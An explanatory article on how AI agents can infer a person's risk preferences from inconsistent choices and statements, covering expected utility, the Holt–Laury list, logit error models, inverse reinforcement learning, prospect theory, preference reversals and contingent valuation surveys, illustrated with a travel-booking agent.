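# Learning human risk preferences from inconsistent behavior and inconsistent testimony

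## What is a risk preference, and how can a machine learn one?

A risk preference is how a person trades a higher average outcome against less spread, or against a smaller chance of something bad. Some people would choose a coin flip for $100 over a sure $45, and others would choose a sure $20 over the flip. Theories of this difference go back to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738. Economists and psychologists now measure risk preferences with questionnaires, gambles for real money and records of what people buy. Computer scientists took up the problem more recently, because software began making risky choices for people. An AI agent that spends someone's money or time has to decide how much risk to take, often with contradictory evidence about what that person would want.

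*Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (Dent, 2026) describes an agent that can book trips, concert tickets and restaurants. Suppose a user tells such an agent that she is cautious, but her booking history is full of 45-minute connections. She has also bought every insurance policy offered to her at checkout. What should the agent infer about her, and which flight should it book next?

Whether there is a contradiction here depends largely on the odds. Suppose a tight connection gets her home two hours earlier nine times out of ten, and one time in ten she misses it and loses eight hours. On average she saves an hour, so somebody indifferent to risk would book it, and somebody mildly averse to risk might too. Suppose also that the insurance costs $40 and covers a one-in-twenty chance of losing $500. The average loss is $25, so she pays an extra $15 to avoid the uncertainty, which fits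 her description of herself. With these numbers, there may be no contradiction. But if she were twice as likely to miss the connection, she would save no time on average, and only somebody who likes risk, has misjudged the odds, or hates airports would keep booking it.

A booking agent that learns nothing about her still has to pick a flight. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had language models choose between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and sure amounts from 5 to 15 tokens. GPT-4.1 treated the gamble as worth about 7.6 tokens. GPT-5.6 treated it as worth about 9.5, which on their scale is exact indifference to risk, and most of the newer models they tested also tended toward indifference. Claude Opus 5 was an exception. It was more averse to risk, and its choices shifted more with the subject matter. The agent's default risk preference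 therefore depends on which model runs it, and there is no particular reason for that default to match hers.

### Putting a number on it

Economists write an option like the coin flip as a *lottery*, a list of possible outcomes with the probability of each. Its *expected value* is the average payoff, weighted by those probabilities: $50 for an even chance of $100 or nothing. *Expected utility* theory adds a step. It assigns each outcome x a utility u(x), a number for how much the person values it, and assumes that people choose the lottery with the highest weighted average of those utilities:

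EU = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + …

If u is a straight line, maximizing average utility is the same as maximizing average money. If the curve flattens as the amounts grow, the second $50 adds less utility than the first, which makes the gamble less attractive compared with a sure payment.

The *certainty equivalent* converts this back into dollars. It is the sure amount that a person finds exactly as good as a given lottery. For the coin flip, a risk-neutral person's certainty equivalent is $50, a risk-averse person's is lower, and a risk-seeking person's is higher.

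To describe a person with a single number, economists usually pick a family of curves with one adjustable setting. A very common choice is *constant relative risk aversion*:

u(x) = x^(1−r) / (1−r)

with the natural logarithm standing in when r is exactly 1. At r = 0 utility is just money, and the coin flip is worth $50. At r = 0.5 the formula becomes 2√x. Then $100 has a utility of 20, $0 has a utility of 0, and the flip has an expected utility of 10. The sure amount with a utility of 10 is $25, since 2√25 = 10. Negative values of r describe people who like risk; at r = −1 the same flip is worth about $71.

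The word "constant" reflects a strong assumption. Multiplying every prize by the same factor doesn't change the comparison, so someone who values the $100 flip at $25 must value a $10,000 flip at $2,500. Mikaelson and colleagues also point out that the curve combines two conceptually distinct things. A person who takes a small sure payment over a small chance of a fortune may want certainty, or may have little use for a fortune. Either one bends the curve, and r alone can't separate them.

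### The Holt–Laury price list

The best-known way of estimating r comes from Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*. They gave people a list of ten choices between a safer option A, which pays $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier option B, which pays $3.85 or $0.10. In both options, the chance of the higher prize rises from one in ten in the first row to certainty in the last. The experimenters then drew one row at random and paid out the option the person had chosen, which gave people a reason to take every row seriously. Drichoutis and Lusk (2014), in *Judging Statistical Models of Individual Decision Making under Risk*, ran the same list in euros and gave the range of r for each row at which a person might switch from A to B.

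| Row | Chance of the higher prize | Average payoff of A | Average payoff of B | r, if the person switches to B here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $1.64 | $0.48 | below −1.71 |
| 2 | 20% | $1.68 | $0.85 | −1.71 to −0.95 |
| 3 | 30% | $1.72 | $1.23 | −0.95 to −0.49 |
| 4 | 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 | −0.49 to −0.15 |
| 5 | 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 | −0.15 to 0.14 |
| 6 | 60% | $1.84 | $2.35 | 0.14 to 0.41 |
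| 7 | 70% | $1.88 | $2.73 | 0.41 to 0.68 |
| 8 | 80% | $1.92 | $3.10 | 0.68 to 0.97 |
| 9 | 90% | $1.96 | $3.48 | 0.97 to 1.37 |
| 10 | 100% | $2.00 | $3.85 | above 1.37 |

A risk-neutral person picks A four times and then switches to B, which has the higher average payoff from row 5 on. Someone with r = 0.5 makes six safe choices and switches at row 7. In row 6, A has an expected utility of 2.71 and B has 2.61, while in row 7 the figures are 2.74 and 2.94. Any r between roughly 0.41 and 0.68 gives this same pattern, so six safe choices can only place r within that range. The range is wider than it looks, because the certainty equivalent of the $100 coin flip is about $31 at r = 0.41 and about $11 at r = 0.68.

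About two-thirds of Holt and Laury's subjects made more than four safe choices, even with prizes under $4. Multiplying the cash prizes by twenty raised the average number of safe choices from 5.2 to 6.0, and returning to the small prizes lowered it to 5.3. Under constant relative risk aversion, the number of safe choices shouldn't have changed. A value of r that describes a person well at one stake size can therefore describe them badly at another.

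A deeper problem with the list is that r depends on the assumed curve as much as on the choices. According to *A Non-Parametric Test of Risk Aversion* (2023), curves of different shapes can explain any number of safe choices. In the paper's experiment, the number of safe choices had no correlation with whether people's other choices fitted a flattening curve, and assuming the wrong curve raised the share of choices classified as risk averse from 30% to almost 70%. A booking agent could still use someone's switching row to guess their choices in similar small gambles, but it should be much more cautious about applying the resulting r to a $900 ticket.

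### Allowing for mistakes

The table assumes that people switch once and that the switch reflects their preferences. This is mostly true, but 28 of Holt and Laury's 212 subjects went back from B to A at some point in their first pass through the list, which no single value of r can explain. The last row simply tests understanding, since both payoffs are certain, and 16 of Drichoutis and Lusk's 100 subjects failed it.

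So a model of choice needs some room for error. The usual device is the *logit choice rule*, which turns a difference in utility into a probability:

P(A over B) = e^(λ·EU(A)) / (e^(λ·EU(A)) + e^(λ·EU(B)))

The parameter λ sets how much noise there is. At λ = 0 the person picks at random, and when λ is large she picks the better option almost every time. (Some economists define the noise parameter the opposite way, so that a larger number means more noise.) For the person with r = 0.5 and λ = 10, the rule predicts that she picks A in row 6 about 73% of the time and B in row 7 about 88% of the time. In row 1, where the gap in utility is large, she almost always picks A. Mistakes therefore cluster around the switching point, which resembles real behavior. Holt and Laury noticed that people often filled in the top and bottom of the list first, and were more likely to cross out and change choices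 near the switch.

To fit the rule, an analyst searches for the r and λ that make the recorded choices most probable. A person whose choices are inconsistent gets a low λ. This is convenient, but it treats every contradiction as noise, even those that follow a pattern. Prospect theory, in which people weigh losses more heavily than gains and distort probabilities, is the best-known attempt to describe the pattern.

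*Discrete Choice Estimation of Risk Aversion* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2014) proves that the rule has another, stranger defect. It can predict that a more risk-averse person will take the riskier gamble *more* often. This happens because the rule depends only on the size of the utility gap. As the utility curve bends more sharply, the utilities of different payoffs move closer together and the gap shrinks, which the rule treats as near-indifference. One example in the paper, which uses another standard family of curves, compares a sure payment of 2 with a gamble that has a 90% chance of paying 1 and a 10% chance of paying 21. As risk aversion increases, the predicted chance of taking the gamble falls to about a third and then rises back toward a half. Somebody who takes the gamble 40% of the time therefore fits two quite different levels of risk aversion, and the data can't distinguish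 between them. The paper recommends putting the error into r itself, as if the person's tolerance for risk varied slightly from one choice to the next. The predicted chance of taking the riskier gamble then falls steadily as risk aversion rises.

Drichoutis and Lusk compared three error models on the same data and got drastically different estimates of risk preference, though estimates under expected utility theory varied least.

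### What a learner has to go on

Price lists are rare outside laboratories. The booking agent has a purchase history, some remarks and perhaps the chance to ask a question or two, and these can be evidence of different kinds of preference. A *stated preference* is what the person reports: a self-rating, an instruction or an answer to a hypothetical question. The traveler calls herself "cautious". A *revealed preference* is the one that best explains what she actually chooses. Hers is harder to name because it has to explain her choices about both connections and insurance. A *reflective preference* is the one she would endorse after understanding the options and reconsidering her contradictions. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) similarly distinguishes stated, revealed and "deep" preferences. Nobody can observe a reflective preference directly,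 but it is arguably the one she would want the agent to serve.

Machine learning has methods for three kinds of data: observed behavior, comparisons between options, and instructions in words.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) looks for a reward function, a numerical description of goals, that would make observed behavior sensible. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function and searches for behavior that scores well on it. IRL needs a choice model, an assumption about how goals, beliefs and errors produce actions. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the observed behavior was optimal. Many later methods use the logit rule, under the name "Boltzmann rationality", with long-run reward in place of expected utility. Even with a correct choice model, the answer is seldom unique. A reward function that is zero everywhere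 makes any behavior optimal, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still describes the problem as inherently ill-posed. Most work in IRL also assumes a risk-neutral person, as Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A learner that makes this assumption and has the true odds cannot explain the traveler's insurance as caution. It would have to treat the purchases as noise or infer that she gets some reward from owning insurance. In the second case, it might buy her policies that cover nothing she could lose.

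In reward learning from comparisons, the person judges instead of acting, which helps when she can recognize a good result but not produce one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a video game and asked which was better. They fitted a reward function so that the logit rule, applied to the total reward in each clip, predicted the answers. They compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. A second learning process trained the system to maximize the predicted reward while people continued to judge new clips. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. The researchers assumed a 10% chance that any answer was random, because people occasionally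 make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious. They left out pairs that people said were impossible to compare. For the traveler, the clips would be itineraries. Each row of the Holt–Laury list is also a comparison of this kind, but it states the odds, which real itineraries usually don't.

Instructions in words are the most natural evidence for a booking agent, because they can indicate both which flight a user wants now and what she prefers in general. In the flight-booking game of *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022), a user sees three flights and describes the one she wants. The assistant has to pick that flight, then use what it has learned about her to choose well from new sets of flights in later rounds. "The flight with the most stops" settles the first choice but leaves open how much she likes stops, or what she would pay for one. "I'm cautious" leaves open how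 cautious she is, and it doesn't identify a flight either.

The agent's evidence can conflict in three ways. The traveler's choices can conflict with each other, as when she turns down a long layover on Monday and pays extra for one on Thursday, with the same odds and the same time at stake. Her statements can conflict with her choices, as when she calls herself cautious but keeps booking connections that a cautious person would avoid. Her attitude to risk can also differ between domains. She may be careful with money and careless with time, and though each habit is consistent on its own, the agent can't infer much from either about how she would want it to choose a hotel in hurricane season.

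## Why do a person's choices between gambles contradict one another?

Some contradictions are random errors. If someone prices the same gamble twice, a few days apart, the two answers will often differ for no reason anyone can find. Other contradictions run in the same direction for most people and persist when the question is repeated. Random errors average out with enough data, but a model that treats systematic contradictions as random errors will keep mispredicting the person's choices however much data it has.

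### The common ratio effect

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between a hypothetical 3,000 Israeli pounds for sure and an 80% chance of 4,000. Most people (80%) took the sure 3,000. But when the choice was between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, 65% chose the 4,000. Both probabilities in the second pair are a quarter of those in the first, so their ratio is the same, and economists call this switch the *common ratio effect*.

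Either choice is sensible alone, but no utility function allows both. Set u(0) = 0, which is harmless because adding a constant to every utility changes no comparison. Taking the sure 3,000 means that

u(3,000) > 0.8·u(4,000)

and going for the 4,000 in the second pair means that

0.2·u(4,000) > 0.25·u(3,000)

Multiplying the second inequality by four gives 0.8·u(4,000) > u(3,000), the reverse of the first. This contradiction holds for any utility curve, so switching to a different family of curves won't remove it. At least 45% of the people must have made both choices, because groups of 80% and 65% overlap by at least that much.

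The *common consequence effect*, which goes back to the economist Maurice Allais in 1953, also violates expected utility theory. Under that theory, if two options pay the same amount in some circumstance, that amount shouldn't affect the choice between them. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, tested this on 156 money managers, using bets on the next day's Dow Jones index. One option paid $25,000 whatever happened. The other paid $25,000 if the index gained less than 30 points, nothing if it gained 30 to 35, and $75,000 above that. Of the managers, 68% chose the sure $25,000. The researchers then replaced the $25,000 that both options paid for a gain of less than 30 points with zero. With this change, 77% preferred the option with the $75,000 prize, and 53% of the managers made both choices.

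In each case the safer option starts out certain, and people seem to lose more than the arithmetic allows when the certainty goes.

### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky explained these contradictions with prospect theory, and their 1992 revision, *cumulative prospect theory*, is now the standard version. It changes expected utility theory in two ways. People value gains and losses relative to a reference point, usually their present position, instead of valuing total wealth. They also weight each outcome by a distorted version of its probability.

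The value function has one branch for gains and another for losses:

v(x) = x^α, if x ≥ 0

v(x) = −k·(−x)^β, if x < 0

The exponents make both branches flatten as the amounts grow. The multiplier k is *loss aversion*, the extra weight of a loss over an equal gain. (Economists usually write it as λ, but it has nothing to do with the noise parameter λ in the logit rule.) The weighting function for gains is

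w⁺(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1−p)^γ)^(1/γ)

and the one for losses, w⁻, has the same form with δ in place of γ. To estimate the parameters, Tversky and Kahneman had 25 graduate students spend three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and sure amounts. The median values were α = β = 0.88, k = 2.25, γ = 0.61 and δ = 0.69. With these numbers, a 5% chance of a gain gets a weight of about 0.13, a 50% chance gets 0.42 and a 95% chance gets 0.79. People overweight small chances and underweight large ones, and the weight changes fastest near impossibility and certainty.

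That is enough to explain the common ratio effect. Each option's value is its weight times v of the prize:

| Option | Weight | v(prize) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 for sure | 1 | 1,148 | 1,148 |
| 80% chance of 4,000 | 0.61 | 1,478 | 898 |
| 25% chance of 3,000 | 0.29 | 1,148 | 334 |
| 20% chance of 4,000 | 0.26 | 1,478 | 386 |

The sure 3,000 has the higher value in the first comparison and the chance of 4,000 has the higher value in the second, which matches the choices in the experiment. Lowering the probability from certainty to 80% reduces its weight by 39%, while lowering it from 25% to 20% reduces its weight by only about 10%. Under expected utility, both changes reduce the weight by 20%.

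The "cumulative" part matters when a gamble has several possible gains. The theory ranks them from best to worst, and each gain's weight is the weight of the chance of doing at least that well, minus the weight of the chance of doing strictly better. Losses work the same way, starting from the worst. Suppose a gamble offers a 10% chance of $100, a 30% chance of $50 and otherwise nothing. The $100 gets a weight of w⁺(0.1), or about 0.19. The $50 gets w⁺(0.4) − w⁺(0.1), or about 0.18, even though it is three times as likely as the $100.

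The 1979 version weighted each probability separately, so two 5% chances, one of $100 and one of $99, can get more total weight than a single 10% chance of $100. The theory would then predict that people prefer the worse gamble, unless they noticed it was worse and discarded it beforehand. Weighting probabilities according to the rank of their outcomes avoids this problem.

### The fourfold pattern

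Prospect theory doesn't describe anyone as simply cautious or bold. The same person should avoid risk in some gambles and seek it in others, depending on whether the stakes are gains or losses and whether the odds are long or short. These are the median certainty equivalents from Tversky and Kahneman:

| | 5% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining $100 | $14, against an average of $5 (risk seeking) | $78, against an average of $95 (risk averse) |
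| Losing $100 | −$8, against an average of −$5 (risk averse) | −$84, against an average of −$95 (risk seeking) |

People overpay for a small chance of a large gain, as with lottery tickets, and overpay for insurance against a small chance of a large loss. They settle for a smaller sure amount when a larger gain is nearly certain, yet they gamble to escape a nearly certain loss. In one experiment, 22 of 25 students each showed all four tendencies, so the pattern isn't produced by averaging cautious people with bold ones.

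The traveler's insurance covers a long-shot loss. She pays $40 to remove a 5% chance of losing $500. Under the median weighting function, that 5% counts as about 11%, which makes the policy worth roughly $41 to her. A person with ordinary parameters would therefore buy it, so an agent should not infer from the purchase that she is unusually cautious.

### What counts as a loss

Her tight connections are harder to explain, because the prediction depends on her reference point. If she starts from the long layover, she sees the tight connection as a 90% chance of gaining two hours and a 10% chance of losing eight. With the median parameters, prospect theory predicts that she refuses. But if she starts from the early arrival, the long layover is a sure loss of two hours and the tight connection is a 10% chance of losing ten. Now the same parameters predict that she takes it. (They come from gambles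 over money, so for hours they are only illustrative.)

A person may choose differently between the same two flights, with the same odds, when the wording changes. Psychologists call this a *framing effect*, and a booking site can cause one by accident. "Save 2 hours" beside the tight connection can lead a traveler to use the long layover as the reference point, while "arrives 2 hours later" beside the long layover can lead them to use the tight connection. Tversky and Kahneman treat framing as a separate step that happens before people value the options, and they concede that no formal theory of it exists. An agent using prospect theory therefore has to guess the reference point from other information. A record of how the site worded the options would help, but purchase histories usually omit it.

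### Small bets and large ones

Expected utility also fits a person's choices poorly when the bets vary widely in size. The economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that, if utility depends on total wealth, moderate caution over small bets implies absurd caution over large ones.

Suppose someone would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at any level of wealth. Gaining $110 must then matter no more to her than losing $100, so each dollar of the gain is worth, on average, at most 10/11 as much to her as each dollar of the loss. If her utility curve flattens steadily, the value of an extra dollar must fall by at least an eleventh for every $210 of added wealth.

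This compounds quickly. If one more dollar today has a value of 1, the next $210 is worth at most 210, the $210 after that at most 10/11 as much, and so on. Even an infinite gain is therefore worth no more than 2,310. Each $210 she loses hurts at least a tenth more than the $210 before it, so losing $1,680 takes away over 2,400 in value. She would therefore refuse an even chance of losing $1,680 or gaining any sum. Rabin's tighter calculation shows the same for a loss of $1,000.

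The traveler's insurance leads to the same conclusion. If she has $100,000 and constant relative risk aversion over all of it, paying $40 for that policy requires an r of nearly 190. With that r, she would refuse a coin flip that could lose her $400, however much she could win.

Rabin suspected that loss aversion was the real cause of caution over small bets. The students in the 1992 experiment wanted a possible gain of about $202 to risk $100 on a coin flip. Because the value function scales in proportion, they would want about $2,020 to risk $1,000, which is cautious but not absurd. Measuring each bet from a reference point instead of from total wealth also helps avoid absurd predictions. Giving up expected utility isn't enough by itself, since *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) showed that arguments like Rabin's also apply to non-expected-utility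 theories in general.

Taken together, the published 1992 median parameters imply that a person wants about $274 to risk $100, well above the $202 that the students asked for. Medians of separate parameters needn't describe a typical person, and a learner that starts from them would overestimate a new user's aversion to losses.

### How well the patterns replicate

The 1979 findings have mostly held up, though there was reason to doubt them. They came from small samples and hypothetical money, and many famous findings in psychology have failed to replicate. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020) put the 1979 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, changing only the currencies and amounts. The results replicated for 94% of the questions, and 12 of the 13 contrasts between questions came out as prospect theory predicts. The effects were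 often smaller than in 1979 and varied between countries.

This is strong evidence that the choice patterns are real. It is much weaker evidence for the formulas, because several theories can predict that a majority will prefer the sure 3,000 and then switch. Any one person may also differ from the majority. An agent can reasonably start by expecting a new user to show these patterns, but it should be ready to drop that assumption if her choices don't fit them.

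### How much random error can explain

Repeating the questions in more countries can't rule out random error as an explanation for the common ratio effect. Error can produce the effect even in people whose underlying preferences follow expected utility. Cutting both probabilities to a quarter also cuts the gap in expected utility to a quarter, so errors outweigh it more easily.

Suppose everyone has the same utilities and the same noise, and 80% choose the sure 3,000 over the 80% chance of 4,000. The logit rule then predicts that noise alone will raise the share choosing the 4,000 from 20% in this pair to 41% in the second. But noise can't raise that share above half if people are identical, and Kahneman and Tversky found 65%.

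Lim and Strzalecki (2026), in *Axioms and Anomalies with Finite Data*, propose a cleaner test. They keep the second pair and change the first, so that the sure 3,000 competes with a gamble that has a 20% chance of 4,000, a 75% chance of 3,000 and a 5% chance of nothing. In both pairs, choosing the gamble with the 4,000 prize means giving up 25 percentage points of chance at 3,000 for 20 points at 4,000 and 5 points at nothing. The difference in expected utility is therefore identical, and if the noise is equal too, that gamble should be chosen equally often in both pairs. If the shares still differ by more than sampling error, expected utility plus noise of this kind can't be the explanation. Prospect theory with the 1992 medians predicts that people will choose the sure 3,000 in the new first pair and the chance of 4,000 in the second.

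### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Noise is a more serious rival explanation for *preference reversals*. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported these in 1971, and David Grether and Charles Plott brought them to economists' attention in 1979. A typical experiment offers a safer bet, such as a 95% chance of $10, and a riskier bet with a larger prize, such as a 30% chance of $35. People choose between the bets and separately state the sure amount each is worth to them. Many choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. The opposite combination is much less common.

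Changing the parameters of prospect theory won't explain why people choose one gamble but put a higher price on the other. The theory assigns each gamble a single value, so people should choose the gamble with the higher value and also price it higher. Many psychologists concluded that people have no stable preferences to measure and construct them on the spot, depending on the question. Some economists drew the milder conclusion that one of the two methods, choosing or pricing, is biased.

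In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) asked whether either conclusion follows. In their model, each person has one true value for a gamble but makes errors when choosing and when pricing, and the two kinds of error can differ in size. Suppose everybody's true value for a gamble is $16 and the alternative is a sure $14. Suppose also that the errors follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of $8 for choices and $4 for prices. About 40% of people would choose the sure $14, but only 31% would price the gamble below $14. People would therefore look more risk averse when choosing than when pricing, even though their preferences stayed the same.

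Random error can explain only so much. If errors and preferences are symmetric and independent of each other, then when most choices favor the safe option, most prices should too. O'Donoghue and colleagues checked 323 earlier experiments, and a further 424 in which the same people made choices and gave prices. The safe option did better in choices than in prices in 72% of the first set and 80% of the second, but the majorities disagreed by more than sampling error would explain in only 20% and 12%. On this test, most of the well-known gaps between choices and prices are compatible with stable preferences and noisy answers.

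The test is weak, though, because it uses only the overall percentages. A much more powerful test links each person's choices to her own prices, and in the second set of experiments it rejected stable average preferences in roughly 80% of 84 groups of questions. These rejections didn't support the traditional story either, because choices showed more risk aversion than prices in about half of the groups and less in the other half. Choices tended to show more when people compared a sure amount with a two-outcome gamble, and prices tended to show more when the gamble had three outcomes.

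The stronger test assumes that preferences and errors follow bell curves, but the actual prices were noticeably lopsided, so some of the rejections may come from that assumption. Still, random error explains much of the traditional evidence, though probably not all of it. A booking agent shouldn't apply a standard correction for the difference between what people choose and what they say they would pay, because the right correction would sometimes go in the opposite direction. It could reasonably give one carefully stated price more weight than one choice, because choices varied about twice as much as prices in these data, which suggests that choices contain more error.

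### Why ordinary data hide contradictions

A large dataset of choices is very useful for predicting what people in general will choose. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, ran what was then the largest experiment on risky choice. Their dataset, choices13k, covers about 13,000 pairs of gambles. They trained neural networks to fit the choices while constraining the networks to take the form of readable psychological theories. This method recovered several historical discoveries, showed that existing theories could be improved, and produced a more accurate one.

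Choices13k is much less useful for finding out whether an individual violates expected utility. Lim and Strzalecki tested 4,741 people in the dataset and found no violations, but they also proved that violations were practically impossible because the experiment drew its gambles at random. A contradiction like the common ratio effect needs pairs of gambles with the same prizes and matching probabilities, and random draws almost never produce them. Some utility function will therefore fit whatever the person answers, although it may be a bizarre one in which $30 is worth less than $20.

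Violations appeared once Lim and Strzalecki required utility to rise with money. The questions now made a violation possible for 2,035 people, and 414 of them (about 20%) committed one. When the utility curve also had to flatten, as it does for a risk-averse person, the rate rose to 41% (1,791 out of 4,335). Some of these violations may be careless mistakes. Each person saw every pair five times, and when Lim and Strzalecki kept only the questions that a person had answered the same way every time, the rate under the first requirement fell to about 9% (92 out of 1,024). The comparison is imperfect because dropping questions also leaves fewer chances to detect a violation.

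The traveler's booking history is more like choices13k than like Kahneman and Tversky's questions, because airlines don't offer her the same two itineraries with every probability cut to a quarter. An agent could fit an expected utility model to years of her bookings and find no contradiction, yet learn almost nothing about whether the model is right. If the agent can ask her a couple of questions, it would learn more from a matched pair than from another month of purchases.

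### Treating a pattern as noise

Repeating a question is the simplest way to measure noise. When the students in the 1992 experiment priced the same gambles in different sessions, their answers correlated at only 0.55 on average. Averaging reduces this noise. If the errors are independent, the average of four such answers should correlate at about 0.83 with the average of another four.

A learner that assumes expected utility and logit noise can't account for both choices in the common ratio effect. Suppose a person always takes the sure 3,000 in the first pair and always chooses the gamble on 4,000 in the second. The learner's best fit predicts her first choice with a probability of 85% but her second with a probability of only 39%, even though she always makes it. A thousand more repetitions wouldn't change the fit. The model also describes her as noisy, although she chooses the same way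 in every repetition. A choice model with probability weighting could get both predictions right.

The common ratio and common consequence effects, the fourfold pattern and framing effects are regular enough that a learner should build them into its choice model, while allowing for noise that exaggerates the common ratio effect. Whether the person would want an agent to copy these patterns is a separate question. The learner should treat unexplained changes between answers to the same question as noise. Preference reversals combine regular patterns with noise, and the learner would need both choices and prices from the same person to separate the two.

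The traveler who turned down a long layover on Monday and paid extra for one on Thursday may have switched for a systematic reason or at random. If Monday's screen described the layover as two hours lost and Thursday's the tight connection as two hours saved, framing may explain the switch, and the agent can expect it to happen again. If the two screens were identical, the agent has better reason to treat the switch as noise and wait for more bookings before changing its estimate.

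## Can answers to hypothetical questions about value and risk be trusted?

A booking agent that can ask questions doesn't have to wait for the traveler to choose between two closely matched flights. It could ask what she would pay to avoid a tight connection, or how likely a missed flight would have to be before she took the later one. But these questions are hypothetical, so nothing happens to her if she answers carelessly. Economists have argued for decades about how much to trust such answers. Most of the debate has been about the environment, including rivers, birds and oil spills, where there are often no real choices to study because nobody buys or sells things like a clean coastline.

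### How a contingent valuation survey works

*Contingent valuation* is a survey method that asks people what they would pay for something that has no market price. The survey describes a problem, such as river pollution, and a government program that would fix it. It also explains how each household would pay, usually through a tax or a utility bill. Respondents then either state the most their household would pay (an open-ended question) or vote yes or no on a given price (a referendum question).

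One vote shows only whether a person would pay a given price, so researchers give different prices to randomly chosen groups. Suppose 70% vote yes at $10, 40% at $50 and 10% at $100. Then 30% would pay at least $10 but not $50, another 30% at least $50 but not $100, and 10% at least $100. The average amount people would pay is therefore at least $28.

The method became a public dispute after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska in March 1989. Market prices could measure some of the damage, such as a fishing crew's lost catch. But people who would never visit Alaska also cared about the coast, and they left no trail of purchases for economists to follow. Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, describes how the state paid for a survey that put the American public's willingness to pay to avoid a similar spill at about $3 billion. A separate estimate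 put the direct loss from canceled recreation at $4 million. Almost the whole value therefore rested on answers to a hypothetical question. Exxon settled for roughly $3 billion, including about $2 billion that it spent on response and restoration, and it also sponsored research that concluded the method was unreliable. (Carson worked on the state's survey, so both sides had an interest in the outcome.)

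The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which had to write rules for future damage claims, asked a panel of experts whether it could use such surveys. Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993) gave a cautious yes in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*. They thought a good survey was "reliable enough to be the starting point of a judicial process", but they did not think a court should simply award the survey's figure.

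The panel set strict conditions. Researchers should interview a random sample, preferably in person, and frame the question as a referendum on what people would pay instead of asking what compensation they would want. They should remind people of similar places that the accident left unharmed and of other uses for the money, offer a "no answer" option, and ask them to explain their votes. When the best design choice was unclear, researchers should pick the one that gives the lower estimate. The panel also put the burden of proof on the survey's designers. It would call the findings unreliable if, for instance, many people refused to take part, didn't understand the task, or gave answers that barely changed with the size of the damage.

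### Do people overstate what they would pay?

The most obvious worry is *hypothetical bias*, the tendency to say we would pay more than we actually would. Arrow and colleagues describe an experiment on donations to keep water in two Montana rivers where rare fish spawned. Researchers asked one group whether they would donate and gave another group the chance to donate on the spot. People were more likely to say they would donate than to actually donate, but the amounts were similar among those who said yes and those who gave. This suggests that the bias mainly affected whether people agreed to donate. A 2005 review of 28 studies found that hypothetical values were typically about 35% higher than values involving real payment.

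If the bias were always 35%, an agent could divide every answer by 1.35, but the panel doubted that any mechanical correction would work. Carson gives a good reason for this doubt, which is that the direction of the bias depends on what effect people think their answers will have. Someone who wants a river protected has a reason to tell a charity in a survey that she would donate, because this encourages the charity to start a campaign and she can still leave the donating to others. A referendum with a compulsory tax removes that option, so she should vote yes if the program is worth more to her than the stated price, and no otherwise.

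Economists call a survey *consequential* when respondents believe that their answers may affect what happens. Carson argues that such surveys tend, if anything, to understate values. He and his colleagues collected 616 comparisons between survey values and values inferred from behavior, such as how far people travel to a fishing site. The survey values averaged 89% of the values inferred from behavior, and the two correlated at 0.78. The few surveys that closely matched the wording of a real ballot measure predicted the vote quite well.

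This is fairly strong evidence that surveys don't always exaggerate. It is weaker evidence for the $3 billion figure, because the comparisons need goods whose value can also be estimated from people's behavior, and the Alaskan survey was useful because no such estimate was possible. Carson also acknowledges publication bias. The published ratios tend to be either close to one or very large, as though each side had reported the results it expected.

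### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

A larger benefit should usually be worth more. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) tested this in an Exxon-funded study, *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*. They told shoppers at two malls that migratory birds were dying in ponds of waste oil, and that a proposed rule would make the owners cover the ponds with wire nets. Oil companies would pass on the cost through higher prices. The survey then asked for the most that the shopper's household would agree to pay each year. Each person randomly received one of three versions, which differed only in the number of birds that died.

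| Birds saved each year | Share of the bird population, as described to respondents | People | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | much less than 1% | 288 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | less than 1% | 286 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | about 2% | 281 | $88 | $25 |

Multiplying the number of birds by a hundred raised the average by $8, well within sampling error (the standard error of the difference is about $15). The study could have missed a modest increase but was unlikely to miss a doubling. Arrow and colleagues accepted that each additional bird might matter less than the one before, but they found it hard to see how the first 2,000 could be worth $80 and the next 198,000 almost nothing.

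Carson replied that people who read "much less than 1%" and "about 2%" may have reasonably decided that the bird population was safe in every version. When the economist Michael Hanemann later repeated the study in a similar setting with 1% and 10% of the population at risk, people would pay substantially more in the 10% case. Carson also counted 30 earlier tests in which separate groups gave significantly higher values to the larger good. In two careful surveys, one about pesticide deposits off Los Angeles and one about a conservation area in Australia, people valued the larger good nearly twice as much as the smaller one.

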